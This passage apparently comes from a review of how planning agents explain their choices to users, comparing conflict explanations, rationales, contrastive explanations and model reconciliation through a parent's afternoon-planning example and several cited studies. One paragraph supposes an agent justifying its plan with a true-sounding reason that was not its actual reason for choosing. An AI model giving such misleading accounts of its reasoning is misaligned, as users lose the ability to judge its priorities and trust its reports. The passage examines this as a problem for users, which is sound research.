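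Even when the conflict is computed first, the language model may leave out part of it. When GPT-4o received a plain list of the conflicting requirements for a degree plan, its explanations mentioned an average of 64% of them. When the list also showed which requirements were connected, the average rose to 84%. Explanations of conflicts with fewer than five requirements were complete with either kind of list.

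These omissions matter because the conflicts are minimal. If an explanation leaves out one requirement, the rest can all be met together, so strictly speaking they don't explain the conflict. Readers can sometimes infer the missing requirement, such as that nobody takes the same course twice, but they probably can't infer that a course runs only in autumn.

A reason can also be true without having influenced the choice. An agent might justify including the match by saying the children are looking forward to it, when it chose the match because the parent mentioned it last. The parent could not discover this by asking the children. A goal-conflict explanation avoids this problem because whether goals can be satisfied together does not depend on why the agent chose its plan. For the same reason, the parent cannot learn the agent's priorities from such an explanation.

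### Which explanation suits which task?

In principle, conflicts are the most useful explanation for people who have to choose among their own goals, because they show what each choice would rule out. A parent who hears only why the match and cooking make a good afternoon has to find the other combinations by trial and error. In the 2022 study, people who could see conflicts scored higher in two of three planning tasks than people without explanations. It is unknown whether a good rationale, which doesn't include this information, would have helped as much.

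A conflict explanation doesn't show users that an agent has the wrong priorities. The match, the cooking and the shopping are in conflict whichever of them the agent drops, so learning about the conflict doesn't reveal that the agent undervalues the match. To notice that, users need to see the alternatives the agent rejected and what they would have gained and lost with each. The robot study by Sukkerd and colleagues supports this, since participants who saw such alternatives recognized unsuitable plans much more often.

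Research on self-driving cars suggests something similar. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who got contrastive explanations understood the car no better than people who were told only why it acted as it did. But the people who got contrastive explanations were better at judging who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

An honest rationale could help with this task too. If the agent says it put dinner first, the parent can immediately object. But the parent has to know that this was the real reason, and the exercise study shows how easily people follow a wrong recommendation when it comes with good arguments. It is probably safer to show the alternatives first and the agent's reasons afterwards, but none of these studies tested that order.

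When a user misunderstands the task, naming only the conflict may confuse them. A parent who thinks the shop is open until eight will not believe that shopping after the match is impossible until the system mentions the closing time. Model reconciliation is designed to correct such misunderstandings. The book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes a study in which people judged a simulated robot's route through a building. They could ask for details missing from their map, and most correctly judged whether the route would work and whether it was the best one. According to *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), people asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the route was the best one on their own map, so some may have wanted reassurance.

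*RADAR-X* (2020) presents a planning assistant and a study in which participants had an inaccurate description of the task, which made the suggested plan look impossible. When the system broke its explanation into parts, 83% of participants accepted the final plan. But a study in which the system always has the correct description cannot show whether the same explanation would persuade people to accept a plan that really is impossible.

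The system's model of the task can also be wrong, for example if it omits that another adult could watch the children during the match. The system cannot correct an error it has not detected, so the parent must be able to see its assumptions. A plan with times would help by showing the parent waiting at the match before going shopping.

Krarup and colleagues report that when engineers introduced automated planning for drilling, users at first asked mainly about the model as a whole, to check that it was correct. Once they trusted it, they asked about particular actions. Users of a new planner may therefore need to see its assumptions before a list of conflicts helps them much. However, none of these experiments tested which explanation best helps people find a mistake in the system's model.
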